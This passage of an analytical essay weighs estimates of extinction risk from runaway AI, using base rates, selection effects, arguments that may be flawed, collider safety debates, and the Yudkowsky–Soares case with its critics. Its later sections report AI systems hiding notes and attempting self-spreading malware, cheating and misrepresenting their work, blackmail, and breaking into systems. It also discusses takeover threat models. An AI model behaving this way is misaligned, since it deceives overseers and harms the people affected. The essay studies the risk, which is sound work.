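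He puts little faith in the remaining two classes. At most a few dozen recorded AI accidents have killed people, and he had to extrapolate from those to one that kills eight billion. The yearly chance ranged from zero to one in 10,000 depending on the curve he fitted, and none of the curves passed a test of fit. Product defects are easy to count, but it is unclear which ones resemble a catastrophe. Manufacturers recall more than half of all car models within fifty years, and regulators withdraw about 1.4% of new drugs for safety reasons.

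Freitas-Groff estimated the chance of extinction by 2070 at between one in 10,000 and one in six, depending on how he combined the classes. He estimated the share of resources under AI control at between 5% and 60%. AI could run much of the economy while people told it what to do, so this second range is not an estimate of irreversible loss of control. He expects the combined risk of permanent disempowerment or extinction to lie somewhere between the two ranges.

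Very little in his results supports an astronomically low probability. The lowest figure in the table, the geometric mean for known threats, is about seven in a million per century. To get below one in a million, one would have to pick individual known threats, such as asteroids in this century, and ignore the species and the inventions.

### Events that killed at least one person in a hundred

Most of the known threats on that list have never killed people on a global scale. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, by the Berkeley AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, counts catastrophes that did happen. It combines Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and finds 85 events that each killed at least 0.1% of the people alive at the time. Seventeen of them killed at least 1% within a decade. A draft of the essay, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*,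 lists these seventeen, from the Black Death (27% of humanity) and the Plague of Justinian (15%) down to the First World War and the wars that unified China in the third century BC (about 1% each). Eleven of the seventeen have happened since 1500, or about one every fifty years.

Among these severe events, Steinhardt found that frequency falls roughly as one over the death rate. Catastrophes that are ten times as deadly are about ten times as rare. If r is the fraction of humanity killed, his figures amount to

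yearly rate ≈ 0.0002/r.

A catastrophe that kills 1% of humanity then has a 2% chance each year, and one that kills 10% has a 0.2% chance each year, or about 5% over 25 years.

The pattern doesn't fit the record of smaller catastrophes. It predicts that one with a death rate of 0.1% will occur every five years, but Steinhardt found one about every twelve years. He suggests that historians may have missed some of the smaller events, or that the true curve has a different shape. There is also little evidence about the largest catastrophes. The worst event since 1500 was the Second World War, which killed 3.1% of humanity, and only two events in more than 2,000 years killed over 10%.

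Steinhardt doesn't extend the curve to extinction, and doing so gives an absurd result. With r = 1, the yearly rate of extinction would be 0.0002, or 2% per century, and humanity should have gone extinct about forty times in the past 200,000 years. So the curve must drop steeply at some point above the Black Death. That makes sense, because epidemics slow down when they run out of people to infect, and armies stop fighting. The count therefore gives some evidence about a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, but very little about one that kills everybody.

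None of the seventeen events began with a new technology. Steinhardt takes this as a reason to lower the estimate for AI, and says that being new does not by itself make a technology far more dangerous than the historical rate. He worries about AI because it resembles the things that did cause catastrophes. It can copy itself and adapt, as a pathogen does, and it may be able to coordinate and seek power, as an army does. For the next 25 years, he adds ten percentage points to the historical 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The 5% comes from his count, and the extra ten points are his own judgement.

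Steinhardt also looked at animals, in more detail than Freitas-Groff. In the fossil record a species lasts about a million years on average. At that rate, about 4% of mammal species would have died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, but about 34% did. The losses were 5% in sub-Saharan Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans, and 67% in Australasia, where they had not. Steinhardt follows a review that attributes the extinctions mainly to humans, with climate change making them worse.

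Most predators never wipe out their prey, because they starve when it becomes scarce. Humans were an exception because they could hunt one species to extinction and live on others. Steinhardt concludes that a species is in danger from a newcomer if the species has had no chance to adapt and the newcomer can survive without it. Present-day AI meets only the first condition, because people have had little time to adapt to it but it still depends on them for chips and electricity.

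### Grilo's one in a million

The lowest estimate of extinction risk to come with its reasoning is Vasco Grilo's. He puts the chance of human extinction over the next ten years at about one in a million, roughly the same as his own chance of being killed by lightning in that time. He starts from the lifespan of mammal species. If a typical one lasts a million years, its risk of extinction is about 10⁻⁶ per year. He then divides by ten, because people currently have tight control over the development of AI, and multiplies by ten for the ten years:

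10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 10 = 10⁻⁶.

As a check, he breaks a yearly risk of 10⁻⁷ into a 0.1% chance that AI will soon make the world economy grow by 30% or more in a single year and a 0.01% chance that humanity goes extinct if it does. He has also given a figure ten times lower, one in ten million over ten years. He argued that mammal species mostly die out because of competitors or a changing climate, and that a species living all over the globe can withstand both far better than most.

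If the yearly risk stays constant, his higher figure comes to one in 100,000 per century, still ten times the threshold for "astronomically unlikely". His lower figure is exactly at the threshold. Grilo says he would raise his estimate substantially if AI caused a catastrophe that killed a million people in a year, or if a quantitative model based on real data gave a high risk.

Grilo's starting figure is sound as an estimate of natural risk. Freitas-Groff reproduces figures that the philosopher Toby Ord derived from the lifespans of extinct human species, which range from 6 in ten million per year for Homo erectus to 5 in a million for the Neanderthals. But nobody had advanced technology for more than 99.9% of the past million years, so the average over that period is a poor guide to a century in which people are trying to build machines smarter than themselves. The extinction rate for the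 mammals is also higher if one counts only the 40,000 years in which humans were spreading around the world. Losing 34% of species in that time works out at about 10⁻⁵ per species per year, ten times Grilo's starting figure.

The division by ten is a guess about how much control developers have over AI, and records of mammals cannot support it. It also treats control only as a reason to lower the rate. Other mammals don't build AI, so their natural rate doesn't include that danger, and one could just as well raise the rate to account for it.

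### What survivors can and cannot infer

The 200,000 years of survival have another weakness as evidence, which would remain even if technology had never changed. There is a selection effect, because only survivors can look back on their record, and it always shows that they survived. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) gives an extreme example in which some cosmic process sterilizes a typical planet every 10,000 years. Nearly all planets would soon be dead, but any remaining observers would be on one of the lucky ones, with an unbroken history. Our own unbroken history therefore can't rule out such a process.

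The two wanted an upper limit on external threats free of this distortion. Some of the evidence is straightforward. None of the other planets in the solar system has collapsed into a black hole in 4.6 billion years, and we could have observed it if one had. Astronomers have also measured how often asteroids strike and stars explode. Vacuum decay is the hard case. A bubble of altered space would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path, so nobody could see it coming.

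For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Suppose catastrophes strike at random, once every τ years on average. The chance that a region of space is still intact after a time t is e^(−t/τ). If τ were short, few regions would last long enough to produce a late planet, and nearly all observers would live on planets that formed much earlier than ours. Earth formed rather late, so τ is probably long. The calculation rules out a τ below 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence. Tegmark and Bostrom conclude that external catastrophes that permanently sterilize a planet happen at most about once per billion years, which is a chance of one in ten million per century.

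In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, a comment on the paper, Adrian Kent calls this a fundamental error. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet before it forms, so only the time between a planet's formation and the evolution of observers on it matters. If that takes 4.6 billion years, the planet's chance of surviving that long is e^(−4.6/τ), with τ in billions of years, whether it formed early or late. Frequent catastrophes would make observers rarer everywhere without making them any more likely to live on old planets. Earth's late formation therefore cannot be used to infer the rate of catastrophes, he argues.

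Kent is right about asteroids, supernovae and most of the other dangers on the list. His objection seems weaker for vacuum decay, which would destroy a region of space whether or not a planet had formed there yet. For most of the other dangers, Tegmark and Bostrom's longer version of the paper also relies on evidence from other planets and old stars, which his objection doesn't affect. The limit of one per billion years may therefore still hold, but Earth's formation date is much weaker evidence for it than they claimed.

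Whoever is right, the limit doesn't apply to AI, because it assumes a danger that has been present at about the same level for billions of years. Tegmark and Bostrom state that it doesn't in general cover disasters that become possible only once someone develops a technology, and they give nuclear war and engineered microbes as examples. Their list of external threats includes a hostile race of robots arriving from space.

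Tegmark and Bostrom extend their limit on natural disasters to particle accelerators. Some people had feared that a collider at Brookhaven might set off a planet-destroying reaction. But cosmic rays produce similar collisions naturally, at least a thousand times as often, so a limit on natural disasters of this kind also limits artificial ones. Tegmark and Bostrom divide their limit of one per billion years by a thousand to get 10⁻¹² per year. Kent disputes this as well, because under more cautious assumptions about the physics the factor is only ten. A similar limit on AI would require a natural equivalent, and there is none, because machines that outthink people have never arisen in nature.

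Selection effects distort the record of AI outcomes most for extinction, which would leave nobody to record it. If people had irreversibly lost control of an AI system and survived, they would probably know about it, so the absence of any such case is useful evidence, though it covers very few years. Selection effects do not distort the record of boundary violations.

Selection effects matter less when we study other species, because we can observe their extinctions. We can date the extinction of the Neanderthals from their bones, for example. The figures from extinct humans and other mammals are therefore better evidence of natural risk than our own survival is, and they point to about the same rate, between one in 200,000 and one in two million per year. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) mentions a proposal by the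 risk analyst Gordon Woo to count near misses too, since a record of completed disasters will usually contain too few of the rarest kind. According to one theory, which many scientists dispute, the Toba supervolcano killed about 97% of all humans in prehistoric times. If that is true, our 200,000 years of survival are weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

### Whether any class fits

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write AI as Normal Technology, reject using base rates to estimate the risk of extinction by AI. They accept that no event has a single correct reference class and that events differ only in how hard they are to classify. For a car accident, the choice of past data might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. A Greek exit from the eurozone is harder to classify. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, whom they quote, suggests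 treating it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Extinction by AI is much harder still. Narayanan and Kapoor have looked at the proposed classes, including animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, and think that none of them bears on the most important questions, which are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

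There is good evidence that such estimates are fragile, even for dangers that are easier to classify. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published estimates of existential hazards. In one case, two groups of scientists used the same simple model to estimate the risk that research on influenza viruses would start a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Freitas-Groff discusses a version of the objection, that the two sides will just keep answering each other with rival reference classes. He thinks some classes are still more plausible than others, and that it is useful to see which ones a high or low estimate depends on. His own results support this. Almost all of the high figures for extinction depend on what humans did to other animals, on treating past inventions as a nearly blank record, or on counting product recalls as catastrophes. Someone who finds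 none of these convincing has reason to discount the high figures.

But Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies equally to low estimates. A reader commented under their essay that uncertainty also means the risk could be high, and that policies should make sense in that case too. If no reference class fits, history gives us no probability for runaway AI, which is different from giving us a probability near zero. We can dismiss most unprecedented dangers because we know something about how they would have to happen, as with particle collisions that cosmic rays have already produced countless times. For AI, that knowledge would have to come from somewhere other than base rates.

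Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments owe people a justification for restricting their freedom, so the burden of proof falls on those who cite high probabilities to support restrictions. That may be a good rule for legislators when nobody knows the probability, but it has no bearing on what the probability is. Anyone who calls runaway AI a one-in-a-million event has also given a probability and needs some basis for it. Rejecting every reference class would rule out the comparison with mammals too, and Grilo's estimate has little other support.

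## What it takes to justify a one-in-a-million probability

Grilo arrives at one in a million through an argument about mammals. A reader who finds no mistake in that argument still shouldn't adopt one in a million as their own probability, because they may have missed one. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg show that the chance of such a mistake hardly affects the estimate for an everyday risk but can determine nearly all of it for a tiny one.

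### The chance that the argument is wrong

Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. The figure in a safety report is P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. What people want to know is P(X), the probability of the catastrophe, full stop. The two are related by

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion. It has a 1% chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed the risk is one in a thousand. Then

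P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.99 + 10⁻³ × 0.01 ≈ 10⁻⁵,

which is one in 100,000, or ten thousand times the stated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. A cleverer argument that put the risk at one in a trillion, with the same 1% chance of a flaw, would leave the total at one in 100,000. If the argument had put the risk at 10% instead, the correction would only have moved it to 9.9%.

P(X) can therefore be below one in a million only if the product of P(not A) and P(X|not A) is too. If there is a 1% chance of a flaw, the risk given a flaw must be under one in 10,000.

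A 1% chance of a flaw seems reasonable, because an argument can fail in several ways. Ord and colleagues divide these into bad theory, a bad model and bad calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because the theory of his day did not include radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb exploded with 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones. An argument has to avoid all three kinds of failure, so if its theory is 99.9% likely to be adequate, its model 99% and its arithmetic 99.9%, the chance of a flaw is 1.2%.

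There are no good statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues use error rates from other fields. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. This is a minimum for the share of flawed papers, since many are never retracted. Hospital staff give the wrong drug dose about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained mistakes, mostly in rounding or copying. Caballero's misplaced factor of a hundred is an example from risk assessment itself. A 1% error rate looks optimistic for an argument that few people have checked.

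### The Brookhaven collider

Particle physicists have had to defend probabilities far below one in a million, with much better evidence than anyone has about AI. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start up a collider that smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, by the legal scholar Eric Johnson (2016), recounts how worried readers wrote to *Scientific American* to ask whether the collider might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but he raised another danger that he also considered implausible, the strangelet. Strangelets are hypothetical lumps of matter containing many strange quarks, a type of particle absent from ordinary atoms. A strangelet of the wrong kind might convert every nucleus it touched into more strange matter, until the Earth was a dense ball about a hundred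 metres across.

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, to review the danger. The revised version of their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, lists four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, tiny lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, the collider would have to be able to make them, and they would have to carry a negative charge, since positive ones would repel nuclei. The reviewers considered each condition unlikely. They also had evidence from the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it. Cosmic rays have been striking its surface for billions of years in collisions much like those in the collider, and none has turned it into strange matter.

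The Moon's survival was weaker evidence than it looked. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) pointed out that the first version of the review implied, on one set of cautious assumptions, only that the collider had at most about a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying the Earth during its planned ten years. The reviewers had described this as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". With six billion people alive, a risk of that size means 600,000 expected deaths. Johnson notes that American regulators may act on a one-in-a-million chance of a single death.

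Kent has a guess about how four eminent physicists came to write this. If the collider were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 of them on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been e^(−10,000), which is effectively zero. If the collider has only a one-in-10,000 chance of making one, the expected number on the Moon falls to one, and the Moon's chance of surviving rises to e⁻¹, or 37%. The Moon's existence therefore rules out a near-certain disaster, but it is unsurprising if the risk is one in 10,000.

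After Kent raised the problem, the reviewers refined their calculation and lowered the limit to about one in 100,000, or as low as two in 100 billion on more favourable assumptions. They dropped the word "comfortable" and declined to say what limit would be acceptable. They also accepted that all such limits could fail if strangelets had certain unlucky properties. Kent (2000) noted this change of position in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*.

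A second team had meanwhile found a gap in the argument from the Moon. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would fly off at nearly the speed of light and would probably break up when it hit a nucleus. The collider's beams meet head on, so they might leave a strangelet almost at rest, with a fair chance of surviving. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore looked at the rare cases in which two cosmic rays collide head on in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift into the gas that forms stars, and would later blow the stars up in something like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits the chance of a slow strangelet to about 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. The collider would produce 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the risk is at most

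2 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁹ = 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year,

or one in 500 million. Dar and colleagues concluded that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. This does not follow, as Kent pointed out. If the yearly risk were exactly at their limit, running the collider for that long would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

Jaffe and colleagues found a gap in their argument too, because the limit disappears if strangelets live for longer than a ten-millionth of a second but decay before they get into a star. Both teams thought the collider was safe, but each had found a flaw in the other's reasoning. Five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom showed that arguments of this kind had overlooked the selection effect. Even Kent's criticism contained a mistake. His published paper gave the reviewers' first limit as one in 5,000 because he had accidentally doubled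 the risk. Kent corrected the figure in 2015, after Johnson couldn't reproduce it.

Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the supernova argument. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, more than a million times the yearly risk it was meant to establish.

None of this makes the collider dangerous. The figures are upper limits, and Kent stresses that the true risk may be zero. Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on theory, and they rightly note that the odd assumptions that would invalidate the evidence from the Moon or the stars do not make a dangerous strangelet more likely.

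### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, went through a similar debate about black holes before it opened the more powerful Large Hadron Collider in 2008. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how the case for safety kept changing. In 1999 physicists gave assurances that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider might, if space has extra dimensions. CERN argued in a 2003 report that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which nobody has observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory behind Hawking radiation questioned it, and CERN commissioned new work.

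The new case relied heavily on evidence from cosmic rays. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculate that cosmic-ray collisions have produced the equivalent of the collider's whole programme about 100,000 times on Earth and about 10³¹ times across the visible universe. As with strangelets, a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass through a planet. But white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop one, and these stars still exist. Ellis and colleagues conclude that there is no basis for any conceivable threat.

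Ord and colleagues admire how the underlying analysis fits together. Its first argument is that black holes would evaporate. The second is that if they didn't, they would keep an electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago and done no harm. If that argument also fails, the survival of dense stars rules out black holes that grow quickly. A disaster would require all three arguments to be wrong. If two arguments each have an independent 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. But independence is hard to secure. Kent warned that the theoretical and observational cases for Brookhaven's safety shared assumptions, so one mistake could damage both.

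Even so, Ord and colleagues did not think the report settled the question. Suppose society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, P(X|not A) × P(not A) would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If only one in 10,000 arguments of this quality were seriously flawed, the risk given a flaw would still have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no argument for a figure that low. They asked for further work on these numbers by a group that included people from outside physics.

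Ord and colleagues may have been too strict about the 0.15%. P(X|not A) is the risk that remains if the safety argument is wrong, and the rest of physics would still hold in that case. Several improbable things would still have to be true before a collision could destroy the Earth. But they were right that nobody had set this out as an estimate. The collider has since run for years without disaster, but that doesn't settle the dispute, because we would almost certainly have survived whether the risk was one in a million or one in a billion.

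### What physicists have and AI researchers lack

Natural cosmic-ray collisions are such strong evidence about the collider's safety because many cosmic rays carry more energy than its beams. Collisions in the new machine's range had therefore already happened before anyone switched it on. AI developers lack comparable evidence because every system they have tested is less capable than the ones they plan to build. The good behaviour of a weaker system is evidence about a stronger one only to the extent that the two behave alike.

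Physicists could also use a tested theory to work out which properties a dangerous strangelet would need. Nobody has a comparable theory for predicting what an AI system will pursue after training. The researchers who trained an agent to collect a coin learned what it was actually doing only when they moved the coin, because they had no equation to predict it.

The existing arguments for an astronomically small risk from AI are also much less thorough than the collider reports. Omaar and Kelly offer only comparisons, and Grilo's calculation rests partly on a guess. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Grilo's argument is wrong, and that if it is, the risk of extinction over the next ten years is one in a thousand. The total risk is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times his figure. To keep the total near one in a million, he would need a separate reason to think the risk is about one in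 100,000 or less even if his argument fails.

A precise figure can also have no calculation behind it. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere or the oceans had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent looked for this calculation. The Los Alamos report on the subject explains why the reaction could not be expected to spread, but it gives no probability and no way to derive one. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made the number up, and thought it much too high.

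### One in a million against human-level AI

In 2015 the Global Priorities Project published an online calculator for the risk from AI. The lowest probability users could choose for dangerous superintelligence within a century was 0.01%, and several people complained that this was far too high. One put the chance of even human-level AI this century at perhaps one in a million or less. Scott Alexander replied on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex.

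Alexander began with experiments in which people answer true-or-false trivia questions and say how sure they are. Those who claimed to be 99% sure were wrong about 20% of the time. Those who gave themselves a one-in-a-million chance of error were wrong about 5% of the time. A person entitled to such confidence should be able to make a million similar predictions and get only one wrong. Alexander calculated that these predictions, at 25 to the page, would fill 27 books as long as *War and Peace*, and all of them would have to be about the technology of the next hundred years. Experts have done badly at predicting technology. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903.

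The trivia results don't show that human-level AI has a 5% chance, and the anecdotes are selective, because people forget the experts who correctly said that something wouldn't work. Alexander's better argument is that a one-in-a-million estimate has to cover every route to human-level AI, including those the person making it has never thought of. Suppose there is a 1% chance that genetic engineering will produce people far cleverer than anyone who has ever lived, and a 1% chance that such people would then build human-level AI. That route alone has a probability of one in 10,000, so anyone who says one in a million has to reject those odds.

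He also cited a survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers. They gave human-level AI a chance of more than 70% within a century. Given human-level AI, they put superintelligence at 50% and an existential catastrophe at 10%. Alexander multiplied all three to get a risk of about 4%. (He says the commenter was 300,000 times as confident as the experts. The ratio of 70% to one in a million is 700,000, so he seems to have used the remaining 30% by mistake.)

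These forecasts cover a century, so nobody can score them yet, but the evidence from the first eleven years counts against the commenter's. AI agents now write most of the new code at one of the leading AI companies, and some have broken into other companies' systems. Suppose that progress like this was a hundred times as likely if human-level AI is coming this century as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the experts' 70% should then rise to 99.6%, and the commenter's one in a million to one in 10,000. The commenter would still be almost certain that human-level AI won't arrive this century. Someone who starts out that confident can see a lot of contrary evidence without changing their mind. Fast progress doesn't show whether the survey's 10% for a catastrophe is right, though it does mean that forecast will be tested sooner.

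### When a tiny probability is sound

People can be sure of some things at odds of a million to one. Alexander's example is that a given person will not win the lottery tomorrow, and the formula shows why that is reasonable. Take a lottery with 100 million tickets, and suppose there is a 1% chance that the buyer has misread the rules and there are really only a million. The chance of winning is

10⁻⁸ × 0.99 + 10⁻⁶ × 0.01 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸.

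Allowing for a possible misreading of the rules only doubles the estimated chance of winning, because a buyer who has misread them still holds one ticket among very many. Alexander makes a similar case for Pythagoras' theorem. If 5,000 great theorems have each stood for 200 years on average and none has been disproved, that is a million theorem-years without a failure.

But such a model has to be the right one. About 150 million Americans were eligible to become president in 2016, but that did not make Hillary Clinton's chance of winning one in 150 million. Alexander also mentions a group of investment bankers who gave their trading strategy a one in 10¹³⁵ chance of missing its targets in a given year. The strategy missed its targets the next year, when the financial crisis began.

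Some people object that the formula would forbid everything, since no argument can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of any way in which a pencil could do this, so holding it seems just as likely to end in disaster, and the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose a report estimates a risk at one in a billion, and their method would raise that to one in a million. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the report's estimate should stand, the 10% chance that it is right raises the risk to about one in ten million, a hundred times what the report claimed.

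The formula does not supply P(X|not A), and the one in a thousand in the first example was invented. If it had been one in ten million, the total would have been two in a billion, and the possible flaw would hardly have mattered. So the fact that an argument might be wrong does not by itself show that the risk is serious. For AI, estimating P(X|not A) requires an account of what very capable systems would do and whether people could stop them.

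The same doubt applies to arguments for near-certain doom. Suppose such an argument puts humanity's chance of survival at one in a million, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 50% chance of survival if it is. The overall chance of survival is then about 5%, which is 50,000 times higher. Extreme confidence is common on both sides of open questions. In a survey of about 1,400 readers of the website Less Wrong that Alexander looked at, some 80 were at least 99.9% sure that there are intelligent aliens elsewhere in our galaxy, and some 170 were at least 99.9% sure that there are none. One of these groups must be wrong, so at least 80 or so people were almost certain of something false.

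## The argument that runaway AI is likely

People who expect runaway AI do have an account of what very capable systems would do. Its best-known version is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they regard losing control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI. Their case rests on four premises:

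1. Companies have strong incentives to build systems more capable than people, and will probably succeed.
2. Training shapes how a system behaves without fixing what it pursues.
3. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to keep running and to acquire resources.
4. Once a system is capable enough to take control, people get no second attempt.

None of these premises involves anyone who means harm. *IABIED Book Review*, a long assessment of the book, explains that Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to aim such an AI at any chosen goal, so it hardly matters who builds it. They are not worried about criminals misusing AI, or even about programmers choosing a foolish objective. The AI needn't be hostile either. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the book's online supplement, the most likely outcome is that an AI uses up the Earth's resources for its own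 purposes and people die as a side effect. On this view, an accident will happen if everyone carries on as usual.

The supplement adds that the book's title does not express complete certainty. It compares the title to a shout to a friend who is about to drink poison, even though the friend might conceivably survive.

Some defenders accept similar premises but draw a weaker conclusion. The machine-learning researcher Krakovna (2015) argues in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* that general AI would threaten humanity's survival even if progress were gradual, but she does not call disaster nearly certain.

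### Building systems more capable than people

Krakovna points out that there is no particular reason to think human intelligence is the maximum, and that researchers, companies and governments all gain from building the most powerful AI they can as fast as possible. Companies have since acted on these incentives. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the leading AI companies are spending a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

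The best objection is that companies want useful systems, and a useful system need not pursue goals in a dangerous way. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes a spectrum from a thermostat to a "utility maximizer", which always does whatever most increases some fixed measure. To keep a room at 68 degrees, a maximizer would buy up companies and build a mining empire. A robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules would be near the thermostat's end of the spectrum, and would have no tendency to look for strange new ways to do the job. Grace argues that if maximizers are as destructive as the argument claims, customers will notice milder forms of the damage and buy systems that behave less like maximizers, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules.

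Part of Grace's argument is now out of date. She sketched a future in which most demand was for systems that turn an input into an output, like an image generator, and agents were a small part of the economy. But Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Chan and colleagues note that companies delegate to current systems even though those systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat and misrepresent their work. Still, an agent that works for days on a task is not necessarily a maximizer, so Grace's point about the degree of goal-directedness still holds.

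Grace also doubts that a system smarter than any person would be more powerful than humanity. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who struggles all day for a pot of water, with Bob, an average American who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from his society. Similarly, the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann on the staff. So we should not expect a slightly superhuman machine to invent better weapons than a whole society can.

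That objection is strong against one machine and much weaker against millions of copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a human working day. The available computing power would therefore support

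10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷,

or 20 million researchers' worth of work, with an error of perhaps a factor of ten either way. Leading companies currently employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's do.

Grace thought that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. She added that what matters is how much of their total effort would serve their own goals instead of their owners'. That depends on what training does.

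### What training does to a system's goals

Developers train a model by gradient descent, which adjusts the model's internal numbers little by little until its outputs score well. The score depends only on the outputs, and different goals can produce the same outputs. In the coin-collecting experiment, "go to the coin" and "go to the end of the level" earned identical scores until the researchers moved the coin. *IABIED Book Review* notes that "go to a yellow thing" would also have earned the same score.

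Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people ended up wanting sweet food and sex. Those wants served reproduction well enough until people invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that this mismatch was small in the ancestral environment and became large once technology advanced. He expects the helpfulness of present AI systems to break down in the same way.

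Their online supplement claims that the mismatch is already visible. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* distinguishes an AI that really wants to help from one with stranger drives that happen to make it helpful under ordinary conditions. Both would behave well most of the time, so telling them apart requires looking at unusual cases. Its examples include an early version of Claude Opus 4 that hid notes for itself and tried to write self-spreading malware, and chatbots that encouraged users' delusions. The chatbots are the more informative example because they readily agree, if asked, that encouraging delusions is harmful, so a model can evidently know what its developers want and do something else.

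Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject both the analogy with evolution and the evidence. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, whose work some of their critics say will destroy the world. They argue that evolution can alter only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network directly, which makes it more like learning in a human brain. A child who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably learn to think so too. They also argue that the misbehaviour in the supplement's list is rare, and that it fits a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives, because blackmail, cheating, flattery and antisemitism are all human behaviours.

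Grace thinks an AI's values might also end up close enough to ours. Yudkowsky once argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out a single component, such as boredom, could lead to a future in which one pleasant moment repeats forever. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet models trained on photographs of faces do not leave out noses. If AI learned human values as accurately as it has learned faces, the remaining error might be no larger than the differences between people's values. She makes an exception for a system that understood its situation and only pretended to share the intended goal, because its real goal could be almost anything.

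The comparison with faces shows that a model can learn what people value, but not that it will pursue those things, a distinction Krakovna made in 2015. People understand what evolution selected them for, and that doesn't make them want it. The objection about human-like drives also proves less than it seems to. A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay pointed out that ordinary selfishness would make a human who became superintelligent dangerous too.

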